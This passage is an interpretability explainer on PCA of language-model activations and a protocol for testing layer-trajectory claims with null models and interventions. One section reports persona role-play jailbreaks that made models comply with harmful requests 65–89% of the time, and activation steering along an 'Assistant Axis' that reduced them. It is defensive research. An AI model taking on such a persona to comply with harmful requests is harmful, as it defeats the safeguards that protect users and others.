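The researchers also projected each model's default persona onto components they had computed without it. The persona lay 3% of the range from one end of PC1, but between 27% and 50% from the nearer end on the other nine components they checked. This supports interpreting PC1 as similarity to the assistant.

Agreement between models could still come from similarities in the text they wrote, since any model will probably write more poetically when playing a bard than when playing a consultant. A version of Gemma without assistant training had nearly identical components, but it was run on the trained version's responses, so the shared text may explain this too.

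Steering provides stronger evidence because it changes what the models write. Lu and colleagues steered with the difference between the default persona and the average role, which they call the Assistant Axis, and found PC1 equally effective. They tested prompts that ask a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Pushing activations toward the assistant end significantly reduced harmful responses, often by redirecting the model to a harmless answer, while pushing activations the other way slightly increased harmful responses. General disruption would not readily explain these opposite effects. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this more directly.

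A gentler intervention changed an activation only when its score on the axis fell below a threshold. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers tried many settings and chose the layers and threshold that best balanced harm reduction against benchmark performance. The reduction might therefore be somewhat smaller on new prompts, though this selection is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

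### A protocol for a 32-layer trajectory

Suppose someone averages the last token's residual stream over 1,000 prompts after each of a model's 32 layers, then runs PCA on the 32 averages. The plot of PC1 against PC2 forms an arch that turns near layer 16, and they propose that the network works in two phases. The following checks would distinguish that explanation from the alternatives.

The first test is to measure the length of each of the 31 steps between layers. If one step is much longer than the others, PC1 mostly describes what happened at that layer. The analyst should find out which tokens and coordinates changed there before interpreting the curve.

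**2. PCA on the steps as well as on the trajectory.** Onatski and Wang recommend always comparing PCA of the trajectory with PCA of its steps. The steps should not be centered, because subtracting their mean would remove any steady drift. The table gives approximate shares for four kinds of trajectory in a space with very many dimensions. In the drift case, a quarter of each step's squared length lies along a direction shared by all steps. The two-phase case is the same, except that the shared direction changes to a perpendicular one in the second phase.

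| What the layers add | Trajectory: PC1, PC2 | Steps: PC1, PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated updates of equal length | 61%, 15% | 3%, 3% |
| The same drift in every layer | 94%, 2% | 27%, 2% |
| One direction in the first half, another in the second | 76%, 19% | 15%, 15% |
| Unrelated updates, with the middle one ten times as long | 91%, 3% | 77%, 1% |

The two-phase trajectory and the random walk both draw an arch that turns near the middle, so they are hard to distinguish from the plot alone. The cosine similarity between steps does distinguish them. In the two-phase case, it averages 0.25 for steps within the same half and is about zero for steps from different halves.

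**3. Comparing the trajectory with both kinds of null model.** The analyst generates 1,000 random walks with the real step lengths. If the real shares of variance, turning point and similarities between steps all lie within the range of these walks, the plot isn't evidence of anything more than a running sum of unrelated updates. The analyst then shuffles the order of the real steps. If the network has two phases, shuffling mixes them and lowers PC2's share, from 19% to about 5% in the example. If the share stays about the same, the order of the steps doesn't explain the curve.

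**4. The analyst can split the prompts in half**, compute the components from one half, and project the other half onto them. If a curve does not reappear, it probably reflects the particular prompts. Reappearing shows only that the curve is common to both halves, and a fixed sequence of unrelated updates would also pass this test.

**5. Intervening on the shared directions.** If the steps do form two groups, the analyst can remove the first group's shared direction from the updates of layers 1 to 16 and compare the damage with that from equally large changes in random directions. If removing the shared direction does much more damage, that would support the claim that the network relies on it. If the two phases do different work, removing each phase's direction should impair different abilities, which the analyst should name before running the experiment.
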